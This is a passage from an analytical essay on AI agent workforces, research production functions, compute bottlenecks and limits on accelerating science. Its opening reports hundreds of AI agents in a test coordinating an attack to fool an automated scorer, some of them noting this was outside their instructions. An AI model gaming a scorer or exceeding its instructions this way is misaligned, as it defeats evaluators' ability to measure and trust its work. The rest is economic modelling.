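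The agents cooperated far more than their separate tasks required. They freely shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents benefiting from others' work without contributing. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. The agents it assigned work to often passed parts of it on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had taken on work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances because the results would help the others.

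This resembles Shulman's superorganism, although the agents that made sacrifices often had little to lose. Coordinators sought out agents with little of their budget left, and many volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of success. One volunteer promised to run such an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently went ahead only after another agent pressed it to keep its word. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared its own version but deleted it minutes before finishing because it judged the risk to its own task too great, which is how an agent with its own goal would behave.

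The cooperation also doesn't show that the agents shared a final goal. Many had impossible tasks, so a general way to fool the automated scorer would have helped them all. An AI system labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group, though the investigators didn't check these labels in detail. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain much of the behaviour without any special loyalty between copies.

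The agents also needed many of the rules that human organisations need. They named owners for shared resources and used the words HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering. This sometimes worked well. When the owner of a shared file didn't respond, a teammate looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and replaced the file only when the countdown ended without objections. The owner later thanked it. But another agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a riskier plan and then went ahead. A third found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its HOLD, and suspected a reckless or malicious colleague.

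After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys and together had sent 429 signed messages. Copies that could trust one another's identity and intentions would not have needed signatures. The coordinator also complained of duplicated effort, and two agents independently invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other.

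### When everyone is wrong together

Copies tend to make the same errors, so even a group with one goal can waste its effort because of a shared mistaken belief. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers their tasks required, but they didn't expect those answers to count because they wrongly believed the scorer would check their transcripts. According to MINT Research, OpenAI ran no such check, and the answers would have received full marks. Most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until the attack began went into trying to get round the nonexistent check.

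The belief came from a plausible reading of a published paper about the test, which any copy could consult and misread in the same way. Agents also passed it on in handover notes. When a new agent with the same task arrived about ten hours after the board opened, it received a file of research and a warning about the strict scorer. That agent later became the main coordinator and assigned much of its work on the assumption that the warning was true.

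The same agents corrected other mistakes quickly. When some of their working environments began to restart without explanation, one agent blamed a shortage of memory. Others reported restarts without a shortage, and the group dropped the idea. When an agent later wrongly predicted the timing of the next restarts, others soon pointed out the error. Feedback probably made the difference. Everyone could see a restart, but an agent shut down after submitting its answer, so it could never tell the others that the answer had passed.

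Some agents still disagreed. One refused to join the attack because it considered the attack malicious, and another vetoed a colleague's plan on ethical grounds, and the colleague accepted the veto. But over 90% of the 533 agents on the board at the time joined in, including some that had noted the attack was outside their instructions.

Patel thinks companies made of copies will face the same problem on a larger scale. He argues that internal planning can be very efficient but needs an outside measure of success, which for a company is profit and loss. The larger the company grows, the more easily its plans can drift from what customers want. A company that took over a whole economy, as Dai imagines, would have no competitors left to show it that its plans were wrong.

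## How much more research a larger AI workforce produces

Even if a million copies agreed on everything, the type of work they did would limit how much they could produce. The best-studied example is research on AI itself. Nearly all of it happens on computers, companies have begun to publish figures on it, and its results could make the copies cheaper to run or better at their jobs. Bostrom also has AI research in mind when he argues that a large workforce of human quality could lead to better minds. Economists have a standard formula for how much progress extra researchers bring, and most of the current dispute is about which numbers to put into it.

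### The research production function

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the idea with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. In the model, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first researcher's first two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power a researcher needs, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If each halving takes one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which the pair finish in a month and a half. Later halvings come faster still, and infinitely many fit into eight months. If each halving takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers and three months, the third takes four and a half months, and progress slows down.

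The general version is called the research production function:

rate of improvement = c × E^λ / A^β

Here A is software quality, which includes algorithms, data and training methods. E is the number of researchers, λ is the parallelisation exponent, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and c sets the units. Doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^λ, and doubling software quality divides that rate by 2^β. In the toy model, λ is 1.

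The ratio λ/β, which researchers call r, is the number of times the software doubles in quality for each doubling of research effort. It is about 1.7 in the fast version of the toy model and 0.63 in the slow one.

This ratio is much easier to measure than λ. If the number of researchers grows by 5% a year and software improves at a steady 10% a year, the extra researchers exactly offset the rising difficulty, and r must be 2. But λ = 1 with β = 0.5 fits these figures as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 0.25. To tell them apart, economists need cases in which the number of researchers changed for reasons unrelated to research progress, and these are rare.

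Estimates of λ for human research therefore vary a lot. In 1993, the economist Samuel Kortum surveyed studies that compare patents with research spending. These studies put λ at about 0.1 to 0.6, though counting patents misses much of what research produces. Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7 for groups of agents overlaps with the top of those estimates.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose authors include Hinton and several other leading AI researchers. They average estimates for three areas of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With that λ, doubling the number of researchers would raise the rate of software progress 2.6-fold, so each researcher would achieve more in a larger field. This could happen if researchers produce tools and ideas that help everyone else. More likely, λ is high at least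 partly because computing power grew at the same time as the research workforce, and the estimate includes some of its effect. Chan and colleagues warn about this problem for their estimate of r.

### Speed and copies combined

The production function can show how much faster thinking is worth compared with extra copies. If n copies each work s times as fast as a person, they count as

s × n^λ

researchers working at human speed. At λ = 0.5, a thousand copies at ten times human speed count as 10 × √1,000, or about 316 researchers. Ten thousand copies at normal speed do the same amount of raw work but count as only 100.

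| λ | 1,000 copies at ten times human speed | 10,000 copies at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 316 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 1,260 | 631 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1.4 | 158,000 | 398,000 |

The formula assumes that progress rises in proportion to speed. That might be reasonable if everything in a field ran ten times faster, including the experiments, because each year would then contain ten years' progress, whatever the value of λ. If only the thinking speeds up, the copies spend more time waiting for results, and the true figure is lower than the formula gives. Chan and colleagues avoid the assumption by counting speed and numbers together as effective labour and raising the total to the power λ. With λ = 0.5, their method gives 100 for both workforces.

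If λ were above 1, many slow copies would produce more research than a few fast ones, because adding researchers would help more than speeding them up. Few people who have managed a large project would believe this, which is another reason to doubt that 1.40 measures only the effect of extra researchers.

The choice between speed and copying matters because both use the same chips. In Dean's forecast, 1,000 fast copies needed as many chips as 440,000 copies at a thirtieth of the speed, so the fast copies do more research when λ is below about 0.56. They produce 43% more at λ = 0.5, despite writing less than a tenth as many tokens, but less than half as much at λ = 0.7. Plausible values of λ fall on both sides of 0.56, so a company would have to try both arrangements to find out which produces more. It would probably use a mixture, with fast copies for work that has to happen in order and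 slow ones for the rest.

### Fixed computing power

AI researchers need chips to run their experiments as well as to run the copies that plan those experiments. A new training method may seem promising in theory and fail in practice, and often the only way to find out is to train a model with it. If the company adds copies without getting more chips, the main result is that more experiments are waiting to run.

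OpenAI's records suggest that its researchers had a queue of experiments ready to run. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips allocated to certain training experiments with models of that class fell by 59% in a week. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), extra work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

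Economists call research labour and computing power complementary inputs if each adds little when the other is held fixed. They usually describe this with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of progress, K is computing power and L is research labour, all measured relative to today, so each starts at 1. The halves give computing power and labour equal weight. ρ measures how easily each can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable, and the further ρ falls below zero, the less it helps to increase one without the other.

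If ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero as labour increases, and the formula approaches (½)^−5, which is 32. Even unlimited labour could then make progress at most 32 times as fast. Other values of ρ give very different ceilings.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
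| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

We can combine the two formulas to estimate what happens if a company replaces each of its researchers with a thousand copies of equal ability that work ten times as fast. Its raw labour rises 10,000-fold, which counts as a 316-fold increase in effective labour at λ = 0.5. With fixed computing power, the company then makes progress about eight times as fast if ρ = −0.2, 18 times as fast if ρ = 0, and 4.5 times as fast if ρ = −0.4. These figures may be too pessimistic, since an estimate of λ from real research can already include some of the harm from a shortage of equipment, which the second formula would then count again.

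### Davidson's doubts about the ceilings

Most estimates of ρ come from other industries. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson says they range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used a study of American manufacturing that implies about −0.4, and suggested that similar bottlenecks would soon stop software-only progress. Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that these figures apply to AI research.

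Some of Davidson's reasons concern the estimates themselves, which usually come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. A workforce of copies might raise that ratio by a factor of thousands or millions, and no one has tested the formula over that range. The estimates also tend to cover short periods. A factory that doubles its workforce this year will have too few machines, but over a decade it can change its methods to suit the larger workforce. Long-run estimates of ρ are accordingly closer to zero. He thinks fast copies could reorganise their research in days or weeks.

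Davidson also argues that a fixed supply of computing power doesn't fix the number of experiments, because better algorithms let researchers run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, so they need more computing power as models grow. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is good evidence against a hard limit on progress, but weaker evidence against a partial one, because the number of researchers also grew quickly and could have hidden the effect.

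Another argument is that companies need only one good way round the bottleneck. They might learn from much smaller experiments, stop failing ones early, write better software to support existing models, or collect better data. If any of these makes good use of abundant labour, researchers will move to it. The constant-elasticity formula can't represent this shift because in it the scarcest input always limits the contribution of the rest.

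Davidson's appeal to plausibility is less convincing. He thinks it implausible that an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up progress by less than a factor of ten, and somewhat implausible that the limit is below 30, so he rejects most of the economic estimates. But the two sides disagree about how much such researchers could do without more chips, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. He also points out that the economic data cover the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that raising every researcher to the level of the best would make progress six times as fast. That is a reason to expect more from better AI systems, but not from more copies of the same quality.

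Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, and that limited computing power probably wouldn't stop an explosion in its early stages. The table above supports this only partly, because with a thousand times the labour, progress is three times as fast at ρ = 0 as at −0.2, a large difference for people trying to keep up. After allowing for the bottleneck, he estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times more training computation in under a year.

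Spending data from AI companies support opposite conclusions about whether researchers can substitute for computing, depending on how computing is measured. Economists examined what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024, though many of the figures were guesses. Computing became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought so much more of it that the two inputs look easy to substitute, with ρ around 0.6. But if the real input is the number of near-frontier experiments, each one became more expensive and the companies still spent more on them, which would mean that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments. Chan and colleagues judge that the limited data rule out an explosion driven by software alone if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. The disagreement over computing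 power is therefore about how small an experiment can be and still predict what will work in a large model.

### Whether progress feeds on itself

A larger workforce can do more than raise the speed of progress once. If its discoveries halve the computing power each copy needs, the company can run twice as many copies, and E grows in proportion to A. Substituting this into the production function gives

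rate of improvement ∝ A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and each improvement brings the next one sooner. Eth and Davidson call this a software intelligence explosion, because it needs no additional hardware. If r is below 1, progress may start fast but then slows down.

Chan and colleagues use their averages of 1.40 and 1.01 to calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

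If λ were 0.5 and β fell in proportion, r would stay the same, but each doubling would take 91% as long as the last, and progress would need more than three and a half years to become ten times as fast. So r determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon anyone would notice also depends strongly on λ. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the time needed for each round of improvement rapidly approaches zero.

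Most central estimates of r are above 1, but several of the ranges around them extend below 1. Eth and Davidson report a central estimate of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. For four less relevant kinds of software, their central estimates range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives later estimates for three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that these have central values between 1.2 and 1.9, but that two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1.

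These figures may also measure the wrong thing. They mostly describe the fall in computing power needed to train a model, while the number of copies depends on the computing power needed to run one. They estimate the number of researchers by counting published authors, which misses people in neighbouring fields and much of the work inside companies. They also come from years when computing power was growing fast, and some inventions, such as the design behind today's language models, help far more when computing power is plentiful, so r would probably be lower on a fixed stock of chips. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including them could raise r.

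The philosopher David Thorstad is more sceptical. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that good ideas become harder to find, so a steady pace of improvement takes ever more research. For example, he cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the number of components on a chip took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

That is strong evidence that β is above zero, but an explosion depends on r. Over the same period, the number of components doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or about four doublings, which makes r roughly 5. If denser chips had designed their successors unaided, these figures would have implied acceleration, even though ideas were getting much harder to find. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough to outweigh the growth in the workforce.

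Thorstad has another argument, which this example doesn't rebut. In chess and several other fields, enormous increases in computing power have brought only steady, modest gains in performance. If the same is true of research ability, doubling A might raise E by much less than a factor of two. For improvements in quality, Chan and colleagues assume that E keeps pace with A, which they call potentially questionable. The assumption is safer when quality stays fixed and efficiency improves, since if each copy needs half the computing power, twice as many can run. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against the hope that each generation will be much cleverer than against an explosion in the number of copies.

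### How many researchers can work at once

Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI researchers reached expert level, a leading developer could run millions of them at today's running costs, compared with the thousands of people it employs. Taken literally, the production function with λ = 1.40 implies that a workforce a thousand times as large would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, so a year's progress would take half an hour. Chan and colleagues don't make this claim. Their calculation starts from today's pace, and they warn that economists have tested such models only on much slower growth.

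Even a small λ doesn't fully solve the problem, because E^λ still has no upper limit. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, proposes adding one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. Engineers have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over, so no number of engineers will double the factory's productivity in ten minutes.

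In his model, effective research is the smaller of the research inputs available and the amount that present methods can divide, coordinate and put back together. That amount depends on what he calls parallelisation technology. Examples include an accurate simulation of the factory, which would let engineers test many changes at once, and better software for organising agents. Once the limit is reached, adding researchers doesn't increase effective research until this technology improves.

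Trammell describes three possible outcomes.

- If the limit rises at least as fast as the research inputs, the usual models are right and progress can explode.
- If it rises more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology itself, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to keep growth steady, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

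Suppose the number of researchers who can usefully work at once already limits progress, and Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β are right. In this simplified case, progress accelerates only if each doubling of software quality raises that number by more than about 65% (a factor of 2^(1.01/1.40)). If the number rises by only 50%, progress slows down, even though the chips could run twice as many copies.

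Trammell expects automation to raise the limit a lot at first, since copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results without years of training. A company would also lose fewer ideas to rivals, because its AI researchers presumably wouldn't leave to found competitors. But he thinks that shared biases are a serious weakness of present models, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein working with Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make copies more varied. Experiments are harder to speed up, because many of their calculations depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at once, but each experiment takes just as long unless the chips get faster.

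His argument that a limit exists is persuasive, but he doesn't estimate where the limit lies or how fast it rises, and Trammell says that researchers have barely studied this. A developer running a million copies could still be far below the limit, and one running ten thousand could already be above it.

### More agents at OpenAI

Evidence from current AI companies suggests smaller gains than the models do. Naam notes that token use per researcher at OpenAI had risen 124-fold, while the number of experiments had grown only 1.6-fold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* says the 124-fold increase was for a typical research employee between December and August. Since 124^0.1 is about 1.6, the number of experiments seems to have grown in proportion to token use raised to an exponent of only 0.1.

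This greatly understates what the extra work achieved, because tokens are a poor measure of the total workforce. People did nearly all the work in December, so the agents' huge percentage growth started from a very small base. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work, where an agent-workday is eight hours of running time. If agent-workdays grew in proportion to tokens, there were only 0.025 for every day of human work in December. Counting the human day as well, the total would have risen fourfold, from about 1.03 to 4.1 workdays per person, and the exponent would be 0.34.

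The true starting level was probably higher. iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that agents' work at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 workdays per researcher by the autumn. With 0.5 as the starting level, the total rose only 2.7-fold by August, which gives an exponent of 0.47, close to the 0.5 in the earlier examples.

Neither calculation properly measures λ. An hour of an agent's time isn't worth an hour of a researcher's, particularly when people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Adjusting for this would make the increase in labour smaller and the exponent higher. OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly, which could account for some or all of the extra experiments. Adjusting for that would make the exponent lower. Counting experiments also doesn't measure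 progress directly, since agents may help people choose better ones. Naam's comparison also doesn't separate λ from ρ. The extra experiments may have been few because agents got in each other's way, or because there weren't enough chips to run more.

OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answers, given in its second *Research acceleration* report (2026), were 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its people. If a team's output depends on both inputs with ρ = 0, and the two losses would reduce output equally, then computing power has a share of about 59% and people about 41%. Either loss would cut output by about 19%, so staff valued the agents as if they raised the team's output by about 23%. People are bad at answering such hypothetical questions, and some may have expected to keep older agents. But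 the answers are consistent with computing power mattering slightly more than headcount, and with agents helping research without yet transforming it.

The models' rate of progress has changed less than the amount of work agents do. According to iXBT, OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher, but the two versions may not be comparable. Any effect of the agents OpenAI added in the summer would also take time to appear in finished models.

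Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, concludes that the feedback loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, while admitting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains haven't reached the necessary level, but believe newer systems are probably approaching it. The two sides differ less over the present than over how fast automation will spread and how returns will change once AI can do the whole job.

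Naam expects returns to stay low because he sees logarithmic or flatter gains in groups of agents. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of the workforce would add a fixed amount of progress, whereas in the production function it multiplies progress by a fixed factor. If each doubling of software quality also takes a fixed percentage more research than the last, logarithmic returns are too small to compensate, and the feedback loop slows down for any β above zero.

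His evidence comes mostly from many agents working on one problem. An AI company has hundreds of problems, from cleaning data to making chips exchange data faster, and can give each one to a small group. So λ should be higher for a whole research programme than for a single team. It is still unlikely to reach 1, because the improvements have to work together in one model and many groups will have the same ideas.

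Better experiments could separate these possibilities. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and the same length of time to work on it. That would show when additional agents stop helping and how far better organisation raises the limit. Repeating the test with different amounts of computing power for experiments would also give an estimate of ρ, at least for small models. To learn whether the results hold for large models, outsiders would need figures that companies rarely publish. Chan and colleagues want developers to report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers.

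## Waiting for experiments, construction and human decisions

AI researchers mostly wait for computing power, and a company can buy more of it. Biologists wait for cells to divide, physicists wait for builders to finish a detector, and drug companies wait to see whether patients recover. An AI system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person has to wait just as long for any of these.

### Kelly's objection

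In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly objects to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism". He imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears one day in 2045, and predicts that "not much" happens the next day. He argues that nobody could work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data, and experiments on living things take calendar time. He also argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

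In a longer essay, Kelly (2017) extended the argument to simulation. He argued that a simulation can run faster than the real process only because it leaves something out, and that researchers must still test it against the real process, which takes as long as it always did. He also applied the objection to developing AI, since inventing better minds takes experiments as well as thought.

Kelly grants that AI would make discovery significantly faster. His target is instant progress, and he doesn't estimate how large the gain could be.

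### A country of geniuses

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, does give an estimate in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each copy is more capable than the argument from speed and numbers assumes, so anything that holds these copies back would also hold back copies of an ordinary professional.

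He lists five kinds of limit.

1. The outside world is slow. Cells, animals and hardware run at their own speeds, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
2. Data may be missing. Particle physicists already have many theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
3. Some systems are chaotic. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about 20 days, since ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000.
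4. People and institutions set limits. Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits.
5. Physical laws are absolute. No signal travels faster than light, and computation needs some minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, as AI systems invent new ways to run experiments or help build the missing instruments. He guesses that more than half of progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year, often new tools for measuring or altering living things. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, which would fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years.

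One of Amodei's reasons is that the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Another is that many of them could have been made earlier. He gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing method adapted from a bacterial immune system. He says biologists had known of that system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes.

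That example partly supports Kelly. Biologists noticed an odd pattern of repeated DNA in the 1980s. Experiments confirmed only in 2007 that it was part of an immune system, and the editing tool followed five years later. Better thinkers might have guessed the pattern's purpose much sooner, but they would still have needed the experiments.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical about 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten would be the same hundredfold acceleration. Ten years leave time for several rounds of slow experiments, with many projects under way at once, whereas one year allows so few rounds that nearly everything would have to work the first time.

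### A vaccine in 342 days

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine is a good test case because the dates of its main steps are public. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December, 342 days later.

| Step | Days | What took the time |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 2 | Thinking |
| Making the first batch for trials | 25 | Manufacturing |
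| Preparing for the first injection | 38 | Laboratory tests, shipping and permission |
| Early trials, up to the start of the large one | 133 | Volunteers' immune responses and side effects |
| Large trial, up to the application | 126 | Recruitment, infections and follow-up |
| Regulators' decision | 18 | Reading and discussion |

Only the first step, which took two days, was almost entirely thinking. Thinking a hundred times faster would have cut that step to about half an hour, and the vaccine would have arrived after about 340 days instead of 342. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup is 342/340.02, or about 1.006 times.

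This understates the value of speed, since people also had to plan trials, analyse results and read the application. Suppose they spent a tenth of the other 340 days on thinking that held up everything else. The total then falls to about 306 days, a speedup of 1.12 times, and even infinitely fast thinkers would have saved only 36 days.

The vaccine is also an extreme case. Its design took two days because researchers had already done much of the thinking during years of studying related viruses. The trials were unusually quick too. Human experiments often take years, but Amodei says regulators approved such vaccines in nine months, about the time from Moderna's first injection to its authorisation. An ordinary drug commonly needs more than a decade, including years of choosing a target and refining molecules. If thinking accounted for four years out of twelve, doing it a hundred times faster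 would cut the total to about eight years, making the whole process about 1.5 times as fast.

### Reducing the wait

Better research can reduce the total waiting time, which Amdahl's law treats as fixed. Suppose a four-year project has eight rounds, each with three months of thinking and three months of experiments. Thinking a hundred times faster cuts the project to about two years. If better designs also halve the number of rounds, it takes about one year.

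MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, rely partly on this reply. They argue that when experiments are scarce and research labour is plentiful, it is worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of that labour to designing the best experiments and analysing the results. This avoids experiments that a better-informed researcher would not have run. It could save a lot of waiting in medicine, where roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. It would have saved Moderna little time, because the company's first design worked.

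Better drugs can also make trials smaller. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of trials to drugs that barely work, because their effects are hard to distinguish from chance. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Smaller trials shorten recruitment but not the time each patient takes to respond.

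Experiments that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time. One laboratory testing 40 compounds in turn, at three months each, needs ten years, while 40 laboratories need three months. Enlarging a trial can also save time. Moderna gave about 30,000 volunteers either its Covid-19 vaccine or a placebo and waited for enough of them to fall ill. With twice as many volunteers, the wait would have been about half as long, but the two doses would still have been four weeks apart. Parallel experiments also need more laboratories, equipment and staff, which copying software does not provide.

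Simulation removes the need for some experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could often replace them in fields such as materials science, robotics and the study of how the body absorbs and clears drugs. Simulations leave out details, as Kelly says, but often those details don't matter. Astronomers can calculate the next century of eclipses in moments without simulating every rock on the Moon. A living cell is much harder to simulate, because nobody yet knows which details are safe to ignore. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, has saved a huge amount of laboratory work, but its developers trained it on structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

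Changes to institutions could remove paperwork, duplicated reviews and the wait for committees to meet. Amodei thinks regulators arguably should have approved the COVID vaccines in about two months. The final decision on Moderna's vaccine took only 18 days, so meeting his target would have required different trials, perhaps ones that gathered less evidence or deliberately infected volunteers. Some waiting would remain under any law, because a side effect that appears after a year takes a year to observe.

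Faster decisions can also be worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours at ten times its actual speed. They quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and believed that deciding within 24 hours would have led to a different and much riskier course.

### A century of progress in a decade

Despite these limits, MacAskill and Moorhouse think it more likely than not that AI will drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. Their calculation starts from the moment when AI systems together do as much research as all human researchers.

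1. In a model like the research production function, a century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over that decade. They round this up to 1,000.
2. They allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment by requiring ten times more, or 10,000-fold growth.
3. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, which is about ten million-fold in ten years.

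The growth they expect is therefore about a thousand times what they think is necessary. The second step is the weak one, because it assumes that enough extra thought can always make up for a lack of experiments. If experiments set a ceiling on progress, as in Amdahl's law, no amount of extra thought is enough. Their argument depends much more on the ways of reducing the wait for experiments than on the size of the surplus of thought.

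They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century's worth of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. This is true on some ways of counting, but their own list of what the last century produced includes penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear power. Most people who heard the prediction would be disappointed by a decade that produced a hundred years' worth of theorems but no new medicines.

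They expect AI systems to do physical work first by directing human workers and later by controlling robots. They compare the general dexterity of 2025 robots to that of an extremely drunk person, but expect robots to improve quickly and mass production to make them cheaper. If robots could build more robots, the shortage of labor and equipment would ease over time, though the first generation would still depend on people and existing factories.

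### Code that waits for people

Software development needs no laboratory experiments or construction, so any waiting comes mostly from people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for checking before it joins the main program.

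By April 2026, active developers were writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21.2. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. The main estimate, from comparing developers who had taken up AI tools with colleagues in the same month, was a 1.46-fold gain.

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with written human comments fell from 39% to 21%, so the number with such comments rose by about two-thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. Each reviewer was therefore giving detailed attention to about as many pull requests as before, and the company handled the rest with automated checks and approvals without comments.

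That helped the company reach its target, but people still slowed the work down. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging. He and colleagues found no increase in the number of review rounds, but a larger analysis cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly encouraging for automated review. But many faults do not lead to reversals, especially those that make a program harder to maintain years later. The company was also an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects and no limit on spending on AI tools. In its older code, the gain from adopting AI was small and could have been due to chance.

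Some people want to remove human code review entirely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute between those who see human review as the bottleneck and those who want people to remain accountable at every stage. One company, StrongDM, tells its agents that humans must not review code.

Humans do other steps besides reviewing. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It estimated the combined effect of three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

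| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Their explanation is that the previous stage's output and human effort are complementary inputs at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which corresponds to ρ = −3 in the constant-elasticity formula. If θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when it receives 1% more from the previous stage, unlimited input can multiply that output by at most

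(1 − θ)^(−1/3)

The limit is 1.26 when θ is 0.5 and 2.15 when θ is 0.9. The formula holds human effort at the later stage fixed, so the real limit is higher if programmers use the time they save to check and release code.

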